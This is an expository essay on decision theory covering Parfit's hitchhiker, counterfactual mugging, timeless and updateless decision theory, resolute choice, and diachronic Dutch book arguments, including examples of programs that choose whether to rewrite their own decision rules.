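The hitchhiker would happily pay $1,000 to save his life. But once he is in town, he is already safe, and paying would only cost him $1,000. If he is the kind of person who would then refuse to pay, the driver sees it in his face and leaves him in the desert.

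A CDT agent would refuse to pay once in town, since paying would have no good effects, so he dies in the desert. An EDT agent dies too, even though EDT does well in Newcomb's problem. Taking only one box in that problem is good news about what is in it, but an agent already in town knows he has been rescued, so paying would give him no further good news.

The driver needs to be only slightly better than chance at reading faces. Let p be the probability that she reads him correctly, and suppose he values his life at $1 million. Being someone who pays is worth p × $999,000 to him, and being someone who refuses is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Being someone who pays is therefore worth more if p is above about 0.5003.

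In the desert, the man's best plan is to accept the ride and pay, but he can't carry it out because he would refuse to pay when the time came. If someone offered him a free pill that would make him keep his word, he would take it. So he fails both tests. Again no one exploits him, and the driver also does worse than she would have with a more reliable passenger.

Most decision theorists would agree about the pill but deny that it shows anything about what he should do in town. Schwarz observes in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, that the standard view is that it is sometimes better to be irrational. A comment quoted in the forum discussion *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes Joe, who acquires a disposition to ignore threats. This protects him from anyone who makes threats only when doing so benefits them. But Tom, because of a mental glitch, threatens him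 with a bomb. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb goes off. Joe was right to want the disposition, but ignoring the threat looks disastrously foolish.

One participant replies that Joe's last "decision" isn't really a decision, because the pill has already settled it. Schwarz similarly says that if you have committed in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, your later self is carrying out a plan and no longer deciding anything.

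Yudkowsky's hitchhiker pays because his ordinary way of deciding tells him to, not because he has taken a pill. The driver saw that way of deciding in his face, so he can't look like someone who will pay and then decide not to. A critic can grant this and still say that paying in town is a pure cost to him. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate the act by its effects from then on or by how well agents do if they decide that way. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, suggests a compromise in which the hitchhiker pays but thinks of it as cooperating with his past self rather than as a conclusion of decision theory. That would keep the defenders' recommendations but drop their claim to have found the right theory of choice.

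### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has at least had his life saved, but someone who pays in Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor explains all this and asks for the money.

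You know you will get nothing for your $100. A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying has no good effects, and an EDT agent refuses because it is already certain the coin landed tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying on tails is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent who expects to refuse would therefore accept a free offer to become someone who pays, which means it fails the test of reflective consistency.

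But the refuser breaks even whichever way the coin lands, and if it lands tails, she is $100 better off than the payer. She has no sure loss, so this isn't a Dutch book, and anyone who believes that irrationality always shows up as a sure loss has to call her rational.

Dai writes the case as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and the roles of the coin's two sides are reversed. If the agent's code outputs "give $100", it ends up with nothing on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, for an average of $5,050. If it keeps the money, it has $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950. The program also contains the predictor, which the agent has to inspect to see how accurate it is. If the predictor is right with probability p about both payers and refusers, payers gain an average of $5,000p − $50 and refusers gain an average of $5,000(1 − p). Paying is better when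 p is above 0.505.

Counterfactual mugging is also a problem for the defence of dynamic consistency, which relied on "What shall I do if the news is bad?" and "What shall I do, now that the news is bad?" being the same question. Here they differ, because a plan to pay on tails earns money on heads, and that benefit is no longer available once the coin has landed tails. So an agent can conditionalize perfectly, keep the same desires, maximize expected utility at every step, and still reject what she planned to do.

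### Adding fees

A trader can turn the case into a money pump with two small fees. Before the toss, he offers, for $10, to bind the agent to pay the $100 if the coin lands tails. If it does, he offers to release her for $20. The predictor knows about both offers and will pay out on heads only if she would actually have handed over the $100 on tails.

A myopic chooser considers the first offer by itself. Being bound to pay seems worth $4,950, so she gives the trader $10 for it. If the coin lands tails, she buys her release for $20 rather than pay $100. But the predictor predicted this, so it gives her nothing if the coin lands heads. She loses $10 on heads and $30 on tails.

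| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: buys the binding, then the release | −$10 | −$30 | −$20 |
| Sophisticated: declines to be bound | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bound, with no release on offer | +$9,990 | −$110 | +$4,940 |
| Pays on tails without being bound | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

She now has a sure loss. She would have paid up to $4,950 to be bound, so the trader could have taken nearly that much from her however the coin landed. The Allais agent loses money in the same way when she pays a cent to change her default and another cent to change it back.

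She can lose for certain even though she conditionalizes. The theorem that nobody can make a diachronic Dutch book against a conditionalizer covers only bets whose payoffs depend on what happens in the world and not on what the bettor does later. The binding was worth $4,950 only if she didn't buy her way out of it, and she ignored the fact that she would.

A sophisticated chooser knows that she would buy the release, so she sees that being bound is worthless and keeps her $10. The trader gets nothing from her, but she also gets nothing from the predictor and so forgoes a gamble that she values at $4,950.

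She'd still like to be different. If the trader offered to withdraw the release for good, she would pay up to $4,940 for that, on top of the $10 for the binding. Her foresight protects her from the trader, but it doesn't make her later choice the one she would like to make.

So an agent that would like to replace its way of deciding can be exploited only if someone sells it a commitment and then a way out, and only if it buys the commitment without anticipating the second sale. But a sure loss that an agent can foresee does give it a reason to change how it decides, since deciding differently would keep the money. A defender of the reflective test can therefore treat money pumps as evidence that something is wrong, but an agent that avoids them isn't necessarily rational.

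### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Dai looked for a decision theory that wouldn't recommend its own replacement. Under Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it runs, both in itself and in everything else that runs the same computation.

He explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. When you see the one on Mars display 56,088, you can be sure the one on Venus will display the same number, even though no signal has passed between them. You may already have known everything about how each was built, but you didn't know the product, and both displays depend on it.

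A program and its exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma are like the two calculators. CDT treats the copy's move as fixed when the program considers its own. Timeless decision theory treats both moves as results of one computation, so they must match. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so the program cooperates without first rewriting or binding itself. In Newcomb's problem, the choice of an agent that follows this theory and the predictor's forecast depend on the same computation, so the agent takes one box. The agent still chews gum in the throat abscess case, because the computation doesn't affect its genes.

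In its original form, however, timeless decision theory has the agent update on what it has observed before evaluating its options. After tails, the agent regards the $10,000 as out of reach and doesn't pay. Before the toss, it would have preferred to be an agent that pays, so the theory fails the test that motivated it.

Dai's *updateless decision theory* removes this step, so the agent never sets the probability of heads to zero. The agent finds the policy, a complete set of responses to everything it might observe, that looked best before any evidence came in. It then follows that policy in its actual situation. The best policy includes paying on tails, so the agent pays.

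A program that chooses its policy this way can still use evidence, as an example from Dai shows. Someone draws balls without replacement from an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the program states the probability that the ball will be red, and it tries to maximize a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball is red. Conditionalization gives the same probabilities, but the program reaches them by choosing the policy with the best average score.

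Soares and Fallenstein generalize the point. An agent that chooses among policies can always choose to respond to each observation as a conditionalizer would, and usually that policy is best, but an agent that conditionalizes first can't always follow the best policy. When the two agents act differently, the one that chooses among policies does at least as well on average, as judged in advance. It has no reason to pay for a commitment, because it already does what it would have committed to do.

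This doesn't prove that updateless decision theory approves of itself. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what it means to suppose that a computation had a different output. The theory also needs a set of credences with which to judge policies, and its supporters disagree about which to use.

### How the conditions are ordered

A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that an agent that violates the principle of desire reflection is dynamically inconsistent, and that a dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent. The commenter sees no implication in the other direction. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky also says that every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent, but not the reverse. On this ordering, reflective consistency is the most demanding of the three conditions, so an agent that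 meets it is also dynamically consistent and satisfies desire reflection.

Desire reflection comes from Arntzenius (2007), who presents it as a version of the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He names the maxim after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. *Desire Reflection*, another of Schwarz's posts, gives a formula. Let D₁(A) be how desirable A is to you now, and D₂(A) how desirable it will be later. Then

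D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x.

If you suppose that you will later value A at x, then on that supposition you should value it at x now. Schwarz derives this from the Reflection principle for belief, for people who expect to learn things in the normal way rather than, for example, have their beliefs changed by a knock on the head. Suppose you know that whatever you learn tomorrow will lead you to value a holiday at $500. Then you already know that your evidence will make the holiday worth $500, so you should value it at $500 today.

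A woman prefers the opera to the theatre today, but foresees that she will prefer the theatre tomorrow without having learned anything relevant. She violates the principle, and if she gets the chance, she might pay to swap her theatre ticket for an opera ticket today and pay to swap it back tomorrow, which would make her dynamically inconsistent.

Counterfactual mugging shows that this step doesn't work in reverse. Let A be "I am someone who pays on tails", and measure its desirability by how good it would be to learn that A is true. Before the toss, the refuser values A at −$100 on the supposition of tails and at $10,000 on the supposition of heads. She will value it at the same amount after seeing the corresponding result, so she satisfies desire reflection. Yet before the toss she would choose the plan to pay, and after tails she won't carry it out.

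A dynamically inconsistent agent prefers a plan to what it will actually do, so it should bind itself to the plan if it can do so for free, which makes it reflectively inconsistent too. If binding herself cost $5,000, the refuser would rather stay as she is, because the gamble is worth only $4,950, but she would still be dynamically inconsistent. The definition of reflective consistency avoids this problem by assuming that the change is free, but then an agent can fail the test because of an offer that nobody could make.

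"No cost" also has to cover more than money. An agent might reasonably keep a way of deciding that led it to abandon its plans if a predictor punished every agent that edited its own code, or if the agent simply valued staying as it was. Timing matters too, since Ulysses would welcome a change of mind before he departs and resist one on the island. The agent also has to predict its own choices correctly, because a myopic Ulysses sees no need for the ropes. CDT is a natural place to look for exceptions, since Schwarz finds that an agent following an attractive form of it won't always carry out the plans it would choose, even when it learns nothing relevant between its choices.

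Yudkowsky gives the *Alphabetical Box* as an example in which an agent is dynamically consistent but reflectively inconsistent. A being rewards agents for choosing by the alphabetical order of their options, and gives nothing to agents that choose the same option for some other reason. Almost any agent would have a reason to become an alphabetical chooser before meeting this being. But the example needs only one choice, so there is no conflict between a plan and one of its steps.

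That example shows the unrestricted test is too strict, because for any agent, some possible being could make it wish it decided differently. Yudkowsky therefore applies the test only to problems he considers fair, where the payoff depends on what kind of decision the agent makes and not on how the agent reaches it. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor rewards anyone who takes one box, whatever their reasons. Counterfactual mugging is also fair, though the payoff can depend on a decision the agent never gets to make.

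### The successor that a CDT agent would build

Even on fair problems, too many ways of deciding pass the test. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option will keep its rule when offered "keep" or "replace". Yudkowsky accepts that self-approval can be trivial in this way. In the comments under his own post, Dai suggests the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". This rule seems to be reflectively consistent, but the choices it leads to depend entirely on the creator, and another participant calls it "pass the buck" decision theory.

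A more serious example comes from CDT. Soares and Fallenstein ask what a CDT agent would turn itself into if it could choose any way of deciding. If it rewrites itself at time t, it will become an agent that always does whatever would have been best as judged by its causal effects from time t, rather than one that follows timeless or updateless decision theory.

This successor takes one box if Newcomb's predictor examined it after t, because the rewriting affects that prediction, and two boxes if the predictor examined it before t. Likewise, it cooperates with copies made after t and defects against copies made earlier. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls it a "crippled and inelegant" form of timeless decision theory.

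Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show what this costs. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy trading program's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident the program will pay. Before he decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it would never pay, and he knows it has this option.

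If programs like this one always took the chance to rewrite themselves, he would work that out from the original code and leave them alone. But he bases his prediction on the old code, and nothing the program does now can change that prediction. A CDT agent reasons that if he expects a refusal, it is safe anyway. If he expects payment, the virus is coming, and it's better to lose $100 million than $150 million. So it doesn't rewrite itself. If it were certain that the virus was coming, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, because being unable to pay would cost it another $50 million.

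The successor reasons the same way about any code that existed before t. Even a program that rewrites itself on its first day does so too late, because its original code existed before the rewrite. Choosing among policies isn't enough by itself either. Soares and Fallenstein note that an updateless version of CDT refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in this case, because it treats the researcher's prediction as independent of its policy.

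If someone offered the successor a free upgrade to updateless decision theory, it would judge the upgrade by its causal effects from t onward and turn it down. It therefore approves of itself and passes the test, although the researcher can take $100 million from it. Programmers still need to worry about decision theory, because even a clever program will repair only what its current standard counts as a mistake.

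Defenders of the reflective test can reply that they never meant self-approval to be sufficient. Requiring it rules out CDT and EDT, and they then choose among the remaining theories by how well agents do across all fair problems. By that standard the successor is worse than an updateless agent, because it loses $100 million in a case where the updateless agent loses nothing. The successor also treats two otherwise identical predictions differently just because one came before t, the time when the agent happened to rewrite itself, and the other came after.

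It isn't clear that their own theories would pass. In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai describes a game for three programs, two that follow timeless decision theory and one that you write. A random draw picks two of the three to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. The first two programs can read your program's code, but they don't know which opponent they have drawn.

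Suppose you submit a CDT program, which will defect. The two timeless programs will make the same choice as each other, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Both therefore cooperate, and your program gets 6 if it plays. A timeless program in its place would get 5. By Dai's reasoning, a timeless agent that had to play the game itself would rewrite itself to follow CDT.

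Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class of problems for which he had claimed reflective consistency. The other programs respond to *how* your program's decision depends on theirs, not just to the decision itself. They might also defect against anyone who submits a CDT program, to discourage people from submitting one. He conceded that his theory was incomplete about which agent's decision comes first in such a contest. Dai then asked whether it is better to be reflectively consistent or to win, if you can't do both.

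When the defenders reject the successor for losing money, even though it approves of itself, they are already leaning towards winning as the test. But a CDT agent can ask from what standpoint they are counting the losses. By the time the researcher makes his demand, paying saves the successor $50 million, and at t the successor already regarded his prediction as beyond its control. The policy of paying looks bad only from a standpoint that treats his prediction as not yet settled, and the successor has no reason of its own to adopt that standpoint.

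## The case for holding to plans and deciding issues together

An agent that expects to abandon a good plan could change its preferences or pay someone to hold it to that plan, but according to McClennen's theory of resolute choice, it should just carry out the plan. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) defends the related idea that nobody can exploit an agent that settles all its decisions together, even if its beliefs or preferences are incoherent. On both views, an agent can act as it planned without obeying the axioms of expected utility theory.

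### What resoluteness gains

McClennen starts from the kind of argument that people use against agents like the Allais chooser. In *Pragmatic arguments*, a chapter of his 1990 book, he says these arguments are meant to show that someone who violates the axioms will do less well, by her own interests, than she could have done. He then applies the same standard to sophisticated choice. In a later chapter, *The feasibility of resolute choice*, he says that a sophisticated chooser will sometimes pay an entrepreneur a modest fee although she could have done better without him, whatever happened.

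*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) gives an example in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will toss a fair coin and then draw a ball. A woman dislikes bets with unknown odds, as many people do. She values a ticket that pays $100 on red at $33.33, but one that pays $100 on black, or on yellow, at only $20.

Before the toss, she can take a fixed ticket or wait. The fixed ticket pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. If she waits and the coin lands heads, she chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $2 for certain, plus $100 if the ball is black. If it lands tails, she has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

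The coin removes the uncertainty about the odds. If b is the share of black balls, the fixed ticket pays $100 with probability ½b + ½(2/3 − b) = 1/3, whatever b is. A plan to wait and then take black on heads and yellow on tails has the same probability of winning.

| Plan | Value to her before the toss | Value to her after the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then take red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Take the fixed ticket | $34.33 | $21 |
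| Wait, then take black on heads, yellow on tails | $35.33 | $22 |

Before the toss, she likes the last plan best, but once the coin has landed, she would rather have red. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, so she compares the fixed ticket with waiting and taking red, and takes the ticket. It pays $1 less than her favourite plan in every case, so in effect she has paid someone $1 to carry out that plan.

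A resolute chooser waits, takes the bet on black or yellow as planned, and keeps the dollar. An updateless agent would do the same, even if it had never adopted a plan.

### Why would the later self comply?

After the toss, the woman can have a ticket she values at $33.33, but her plan is to take one she values at $22, and it isn't obvious why she would do that. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) surveys the doubts. One comes from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before you need to drink, so you will have no reason to drink, and it is hard to see how you could form the intention while knowing this.

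The philosopher Jon Elster is also sceptical, and advises people in Ulysses' position to bind themselves in advance. Verbeek explains that Elster takes preferring x to y to mean choosing x when offered both. On that definition nobody can choose against her preferences, but this seems to settle the matter by stipulation. If the woman takes black because she planned to, we would have to say that she preferred black all along.

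McClennen thinks the later self has reason to keep to a plan when it is a fair compromise from which both the earlier and the later self gain. Simply having adopted the plan, in his view, doesn't oblige anyone to keep it. The table partly supports him. If the woman had been unable to keep to plans, she would have taken the fixed ticket, which she would value at $21 after the toss. Being resolute leaves her with something worth $22. She therefore benefits at both times, but once she has waited, she could do better still by taking red. Parfit's hitchhiker is in much the same position when he reaches town.

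Some replies appeal to how a choice now affects later ones. The psychologist George Ainslie suggests that people make private rules, and that a single lapse sets a precedent that makes the next one easier. Jean-Christophe Vergnaud similarly argues that if I give in now, my later selves will have less reason to hold out. These arguments help explain how someone can give up smoking, but they don't give the woman much reason to take black in a game she will play only once. The few experiments that Etchart-Vincent cites found that people tend to decide afresh at each step and so depart from their plans.

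Jaffray tries to work out how much cooperation resolute choice needs. He treats the agent at each choice point as a separate self, which judges its options only by what can still happen. If these selves don't cooperate, game theory predicts sophisticated choice. But they belong to one person, so they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other.

At a minimum, the selves could refuse any option that belongs only to dominated plans. One plan dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. This refusal is enough to stop money pumps, since no undominated plan includes paying a fee to get back to where you were. It also rules out the fixed ticket, but the woman would then wait and take red, the plan she liked least before the toss. In other decision trees, selves who cooperate only this much can still end up with a dominated plan, because each takes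 an option from some undominated plan but not from the same one.

To avoid this, Jaffray first assigns various sets of probabilities to the possible events and finds the plan with the highest expected value for each. All of these plans are undominated. Working back from the end of the tree, each self then picks the continuation it likes best among those that belong to one of the plans. Because a self might refuse a continuation that it finds much worse than another, Jaffray also considers selves that will accept only a limited sacrifice, in which case cooperation can fail. The woman's favourite plan beats the fixed ticket by only $1, but to carry it out she has to give up what she values at $11.33 after the toss, so she would abandon the plan if her limit were $10.

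### Risks already borne

Machina's agents don't need willpower, because they still want to carry out the plan when the time comes. In his best-known example, which Etchart-Vincent retells, a mother has one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. This already violates Independence. Since she is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, she should stay indifferent when each option is mixed equally with giving it to Benjamin. The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is just giving Benjamin the gift, yet she prefers the toss.

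The coin lands in Abigail's favour. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the gift, and he asks for another toss. His mother tells him that he has had his chance. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree to his request, and then agree again after every later toss.

The mother counts the risk that Benjamin has already run as part of what she is choosing, so she has no wish to toss again and no temptation to resist. Machina says the same of someone in the Allais tree who still counts the earlier risk of drawing an orange ball. This is an attractive account of people who care about past risks, but it doesn't help the woman at the urn. After the toss, she judges the tickets only by what they may still pay, and she prefers red.

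### What else the case against these agents assumes

Critics often say that anyone who violates Independence will be dynamically inconsistent. Etchart-Vincent shows that this follows only under two further assumptions, which the critics often leave unstated. One is that the agent values a two-stage lottery the same as a single-stage lottery with the same overall chances. The other is that the agent considers only what can still happen. An agent that meets both conditions and has complete, transitive and continuous preferences is dynamically consistent in every decision tree if and only if it obeys Independence.

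So someone who violates Independence has three ways out:

| What the agent gives up | What follows |
|---|---|
| Valuing two-stage lotteries by their overall chances | It can look only ahead and still keep its plans, a route that Uzi Segal has explored |
| Dynamic consistency | It chooses myopically or sophisticatedly |
| Looking only at what can still happen | It can keep its plans, as Machina's and McClennen's agents do |

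Etchart-Vincent puts sophisticated choosers in the second row even though they never depart from the plan they start on. Their behaviour is consistent, but they don't follow the plan they think best. The woman who takes the fixed ticket is an example.

Giving up the habit of looking only ahead makes choosing more laborious. A sophisticated chooser can start from the last choice and work backwards, discarding options as she goes. A resolute chooser has to compare whole plans, and even ten yes-or-no choices in a row can be made in 1,024 ways.

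### Judging by the worst case

An agent can also violate Independence, look only ahead, and still be dynamically consistent in a particular tree if its beliefs suit that tree. A woman might, for example, judge each option by its worst expected value over a set of probabilities she takes seriously. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) use an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. Bet F pays her $10 if the ball drawn is red or green, and bet G pays her $10 if it is blue or green.

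Today she prefers G, because it has a 2/3 chance of winning, while F's chance is only 1/3 if there are no green balls. Tomorrow she'll learn whether the ball is green. If it is, both bets pay. If it isn't, F wins on red, which has a chance of at least 1/3, while G wins on blue, whose chance could be zero. So whatever she learns, she will either prefer F or be indifferent.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved that an agent like this is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of probabilities is *rectangular*. Let t be the chance that the ball isn't green, and p the chance that it is red if it isn't green. Each can be anything from 1/3 to 1, but t × p must equal 1/3, which she knows is the chance of red. In a rectangular set, every value of t would go with every value of p, so the pairs would fill a rectangle on a graph of t against p. In general, a set is rectangular if you can take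 the chances of the possible pieces of news from one probability in the set, and the chances given each piece of news from others, and the combination will also be in the set.

Suppose the woman adds all the missing combinations. One of them has t = 1 and p = 1, which makes red certain, so G's worst chance of winning is now 0. F's worst chance is still 1/3. She therefore prefers F today, and nothing she learns tomorrow will make her regret it.

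But she achieves this consistency by taking seriously the possibility that the ball is certain to be red, although she knows that 60 of the 90 balls aren't. In another example from Bastianello and colleagues, she chooses between G, which she knows has a 2/3 chance of winning, and a bet on red alone, which she knows has a 1/3 chance. But with the enlarged set, red's worst chance is 1/9 and G's is 0, so she bets on red. Bastianello and colleagues accept this because they take dynamic consistency to be fundamental to rationality. Paolo Ghirardato and colleagues, whom they quote, find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that unknown odds don't affect. It is hard to see why someone should bet on the outcome she knows is less likely just to avoid changing her mind tomorrow.

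The probabilities she has to add also depend on what she expects to learn. If she were going to learn whether the ball was red, her original set would already be rectangular. So she can be consistent in one tree and inconsistent in another, whereas Hammond's theorem concerns norms that apply to every tree.

### Deciding offers one at a time

Rabinowicz argues that the usual victims of Dutch books and money pumps all decide on each offer separately. He calls such agents *disunified*.

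Rabinowicz gives an example with three simultaneous bets in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose a man has credence 0.5 that Ann will win an election and 0.5 that Bob will, but only 0.75 that one of them will, even though they can't both win. A bookie sells him a $1 ticket on Ann and a $1 ticket on Bob for $0.50 each, and buys a $1 ticket on "Ann or Bob" from him for $0.75. If either candidate wins, the man collects $1 and pays out $1. If neither wins, no ticket pays. He loses $0.25 in every case.

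Each deal is fair by his credences. But if he considered all three together and could do the sums, he would see that refusing them all leaves him $0.25 better off whatever happens. He might still accept one or two of them, which wouldn't guarantee a loss. So the guaranteed loss depends both on his credences and on his ignoring the other two deals while he considers each one.

The same is true when the offers come at different times, as in an example that Rabinowicz takes from David Christensen. A woman is going to hear a manipulative speech tonight. She thinks there is a 1/5 chance that it will lower her credence in some claim to 1/2 or less, which she thinks would be a mistake. Her present credence in the claim, supposing that this happens, is 3/4. She therefore violates the Reflection principle, though her reason seems good. The bookie offers her two bets before the speech, and a third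 tomorrow if the speech has lowered her credence to 1/2 or less.

| Transaction | Speech fails | Speech works, claim true | Speech works, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, pays $1 for "$5 if the speech works" | −$1 | +$4 | +$4 |
| Today, pays $15 for "$20 if the claim is true", with a refund if the speech fails | $0 | +$5 | −$15 |
| Tomorrow, sells "$20 if the claim is true" for $10 | no sale | −$10 | +$10 |
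| **Total** | **−$1** | **−$1** | **−$1** |

If she could settle all three deals today, she wouldn't accept all of them. She would at least refuse to sell the ticket for $10, since she now thinks it will be worth $15 if the speech works. She loses because she leaves that decision to tomorrow, when she'll see things differently.

Rabinowicz concludes that Dutch books and money pumps support only the recommendation that people who make decisions one by one should satisfy these constraints on their beliefs and preferences as a safeguard. Showing that a constraint is rational in itself requires a separate argument, and he thinks some constraints, such as Reflection, are not. The woman, for example, would be foolish to lower her credence today just because a speech may lower it tomorrow.

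One apparent exception is someone who pays $1.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if a logical truth is true. He loses money on a single bet, so he has no separate decisions to make together. But he either doesn't realize that it is a logical truth or doesn't mind losing $0.10, and Rabinowicz's claim covers only agents who can reason and who prefer having more to having less.

The recommendation still matters to most people. Considering every decision together is hard work, and people can't always control what they will do later. Resolute choice is a slightly weaker form of unified decision-making over time, since a resolute agent can depart from her plan but doesn't. How much an agent should do to avoid exploitation also depends on how much she is likely to lose. Etchart-Vincent suspects that the loss would usually be small, because rival exploiters would undercut one another and victims would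 notice what was happening.

### Levi's opposite view

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that Dutch books show irrationality only when the bets are simultaneous. The man with the election tickets accepted all three when he could have refused them all and been better off in every case.

The woman never has such an option. Today she can refuse today's bets, but she can only predict what she will do tomorrow. Tomorrow it will be too late to refuse today's bets. She never picks an option that does worse in every case than another one open to her at the time. Levi compared her loss to a tax on having certain beliefs or preferences. Changing your preferences to avoid a tax may be wise, but he thought that rationality doesn't require it any more than it requires you to stop wanting what you can't have.

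Levi didn't need money pumps to condemn cyclic preferences either. If the cyclic trader has to choose one of A, B and C, she will prefer another option to whichever she picks, so Levi thought she couldn't choose rationally. Rabinowicz replies that preferences between pairs needn't settle a choice among three. The trader might reasonably judge that she should choose A when all three are available, in which case he calls the cycle benign.

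Rabinowicz changes the example of bets offered at different times. Suppose the woman could settle the whole series today and would stick to her decision, but she still takes the offers one at a time. She could now refuse the whole series, as the man could, so if his loss counts against him, hers counts against her too.

Levi answered that an agent who ignores some of its options is already irrational, whether the bets are offered together or separately. If so, the fault lies in deciding piecemeal, and the losses aren't evidence about the agent's beliefs or preferences. Rabinowicz finds this far too strict, because practically everyone ignores more elaborate versions of the options they consider. He thinks it is reasonable to require that the options you consider cover every possibility, and that if an option you consider is dominated, you also consider at least one that dominates it. Agents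 who decide piecemeal can meet both requirements, because refusing every bet doesn't dominate accepting one particular bet.

Rabinowicz ends up reversing Levi's original ranking. He thinks people have more reason to guard against losses that build up over time than against losses from simultaneous bets. Simultaneous bets can exploit you only if you ignore the other offers in front of you, but everyone leaves some decisions until later.

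However, his changed example answers Levi only if the woman can control what she does tomorrow. If she can't, Levi is right that she never chose a dominated option. Their dispute therefore depends partly on the question that troubled McClennen: whether an agent can decide now and rely on its later self to carry out the decision.

### Does instrumental rationality require any of this?

To be instrumentally rational is to take the best means to your ends. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that this requires people to have acyclic and separable preferences, and to choose in line with them, only if they want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across situations.

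Thoma's argument depends on what we count as a person's ends. Many decision theorists count the person's preferences among outcomes. Thoma argues that, by this standard, both the usual case for resisting temptation and the money-pump argument fail. She thinks we should instead count more basic desires, such as a desire for money or health, which preferences may represent well or badly. On this view, if a temptation makes your preferences misrepresent what you want, you have a straightforward reason to act against them. Except in a special case, you don't also need an argument about plans or cooperating selves.

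Basic desires also explain what is wrong with being money-pumped. The cyclic trader wants money and has lost $3 for nothing. She could keep the money without permanently giving up her cyclic preferences, either by refusing one swap at the right moment, even though she prefers what is on offer, or by temporarily changing her preferences. These responses would frustrate any desire she has for stable dispositions. If she has no such desire, then on Thoma's view she can keep her cyclic preferences and refuse a single swap out of character without violating any requirement of instrumental rationality.

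## The case against any test that spans time

Thoma makes consistency over time a requirement only for people who want stable dispositions. Some philosophers go further and say that no requirement of rationality applies across time. They argue in part that vulnerability to a diachronic Dutch book doesn't prove irrationality, because people who have done nothing wrong can suffer the same sure losses.

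### From conditionalization to Reflection

The woman at the races lost money because she planned to respond to rain in a way that didn't match her conditional credences. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen showed that a bookie can use the same kind of bets when the thing she learns is a fact about her own mind, namely "my credence in H will be r". This gave him a Dutch book for the Reflection principle, which in its exact form says that

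P(H | my later credence in H is r) = r.

If you suppose that you will be 90 per cent sure of something at ten o'clock, then on that supposition you should be 90 per cent sure of it now.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Delia, who has read that kebabs are healthy and has credence 0.7 that they are. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will get drunk this evening and have credence 0.9 by ten. Supposing that this happens, her credence now is still 0.7, so she violates Reflection, like the woman who expected a manipulative speech to sway her. A bookie makes up to three bets with her:

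- Early in the evening, she pays £0.04 for a ticket that pays £0.20 if her credence at ten is 0.9.
- At the same time, she sells him a ticket for £0.70 that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy. They cancel this sale if her credence at ten isn't 0.9.
- At ten, if her credence is 0.9, she pays him £0.90 for a ticket that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy.

If her credence at ten isn't 0.9, she loses £0.04 on the first ticket and nothing else happens. If it is 0.9, she makes £0.16 on the first ticket and loses £0.20 on the other two, so again she is £0.04 poorer.

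### Drink, drugs and forgotten breakfasts

Reflection requires Delia to defer now to whatever she will think about kebabs at ten, even though she may be drunk by then. She has good reason not to, and few people would call her irrational for refusing.

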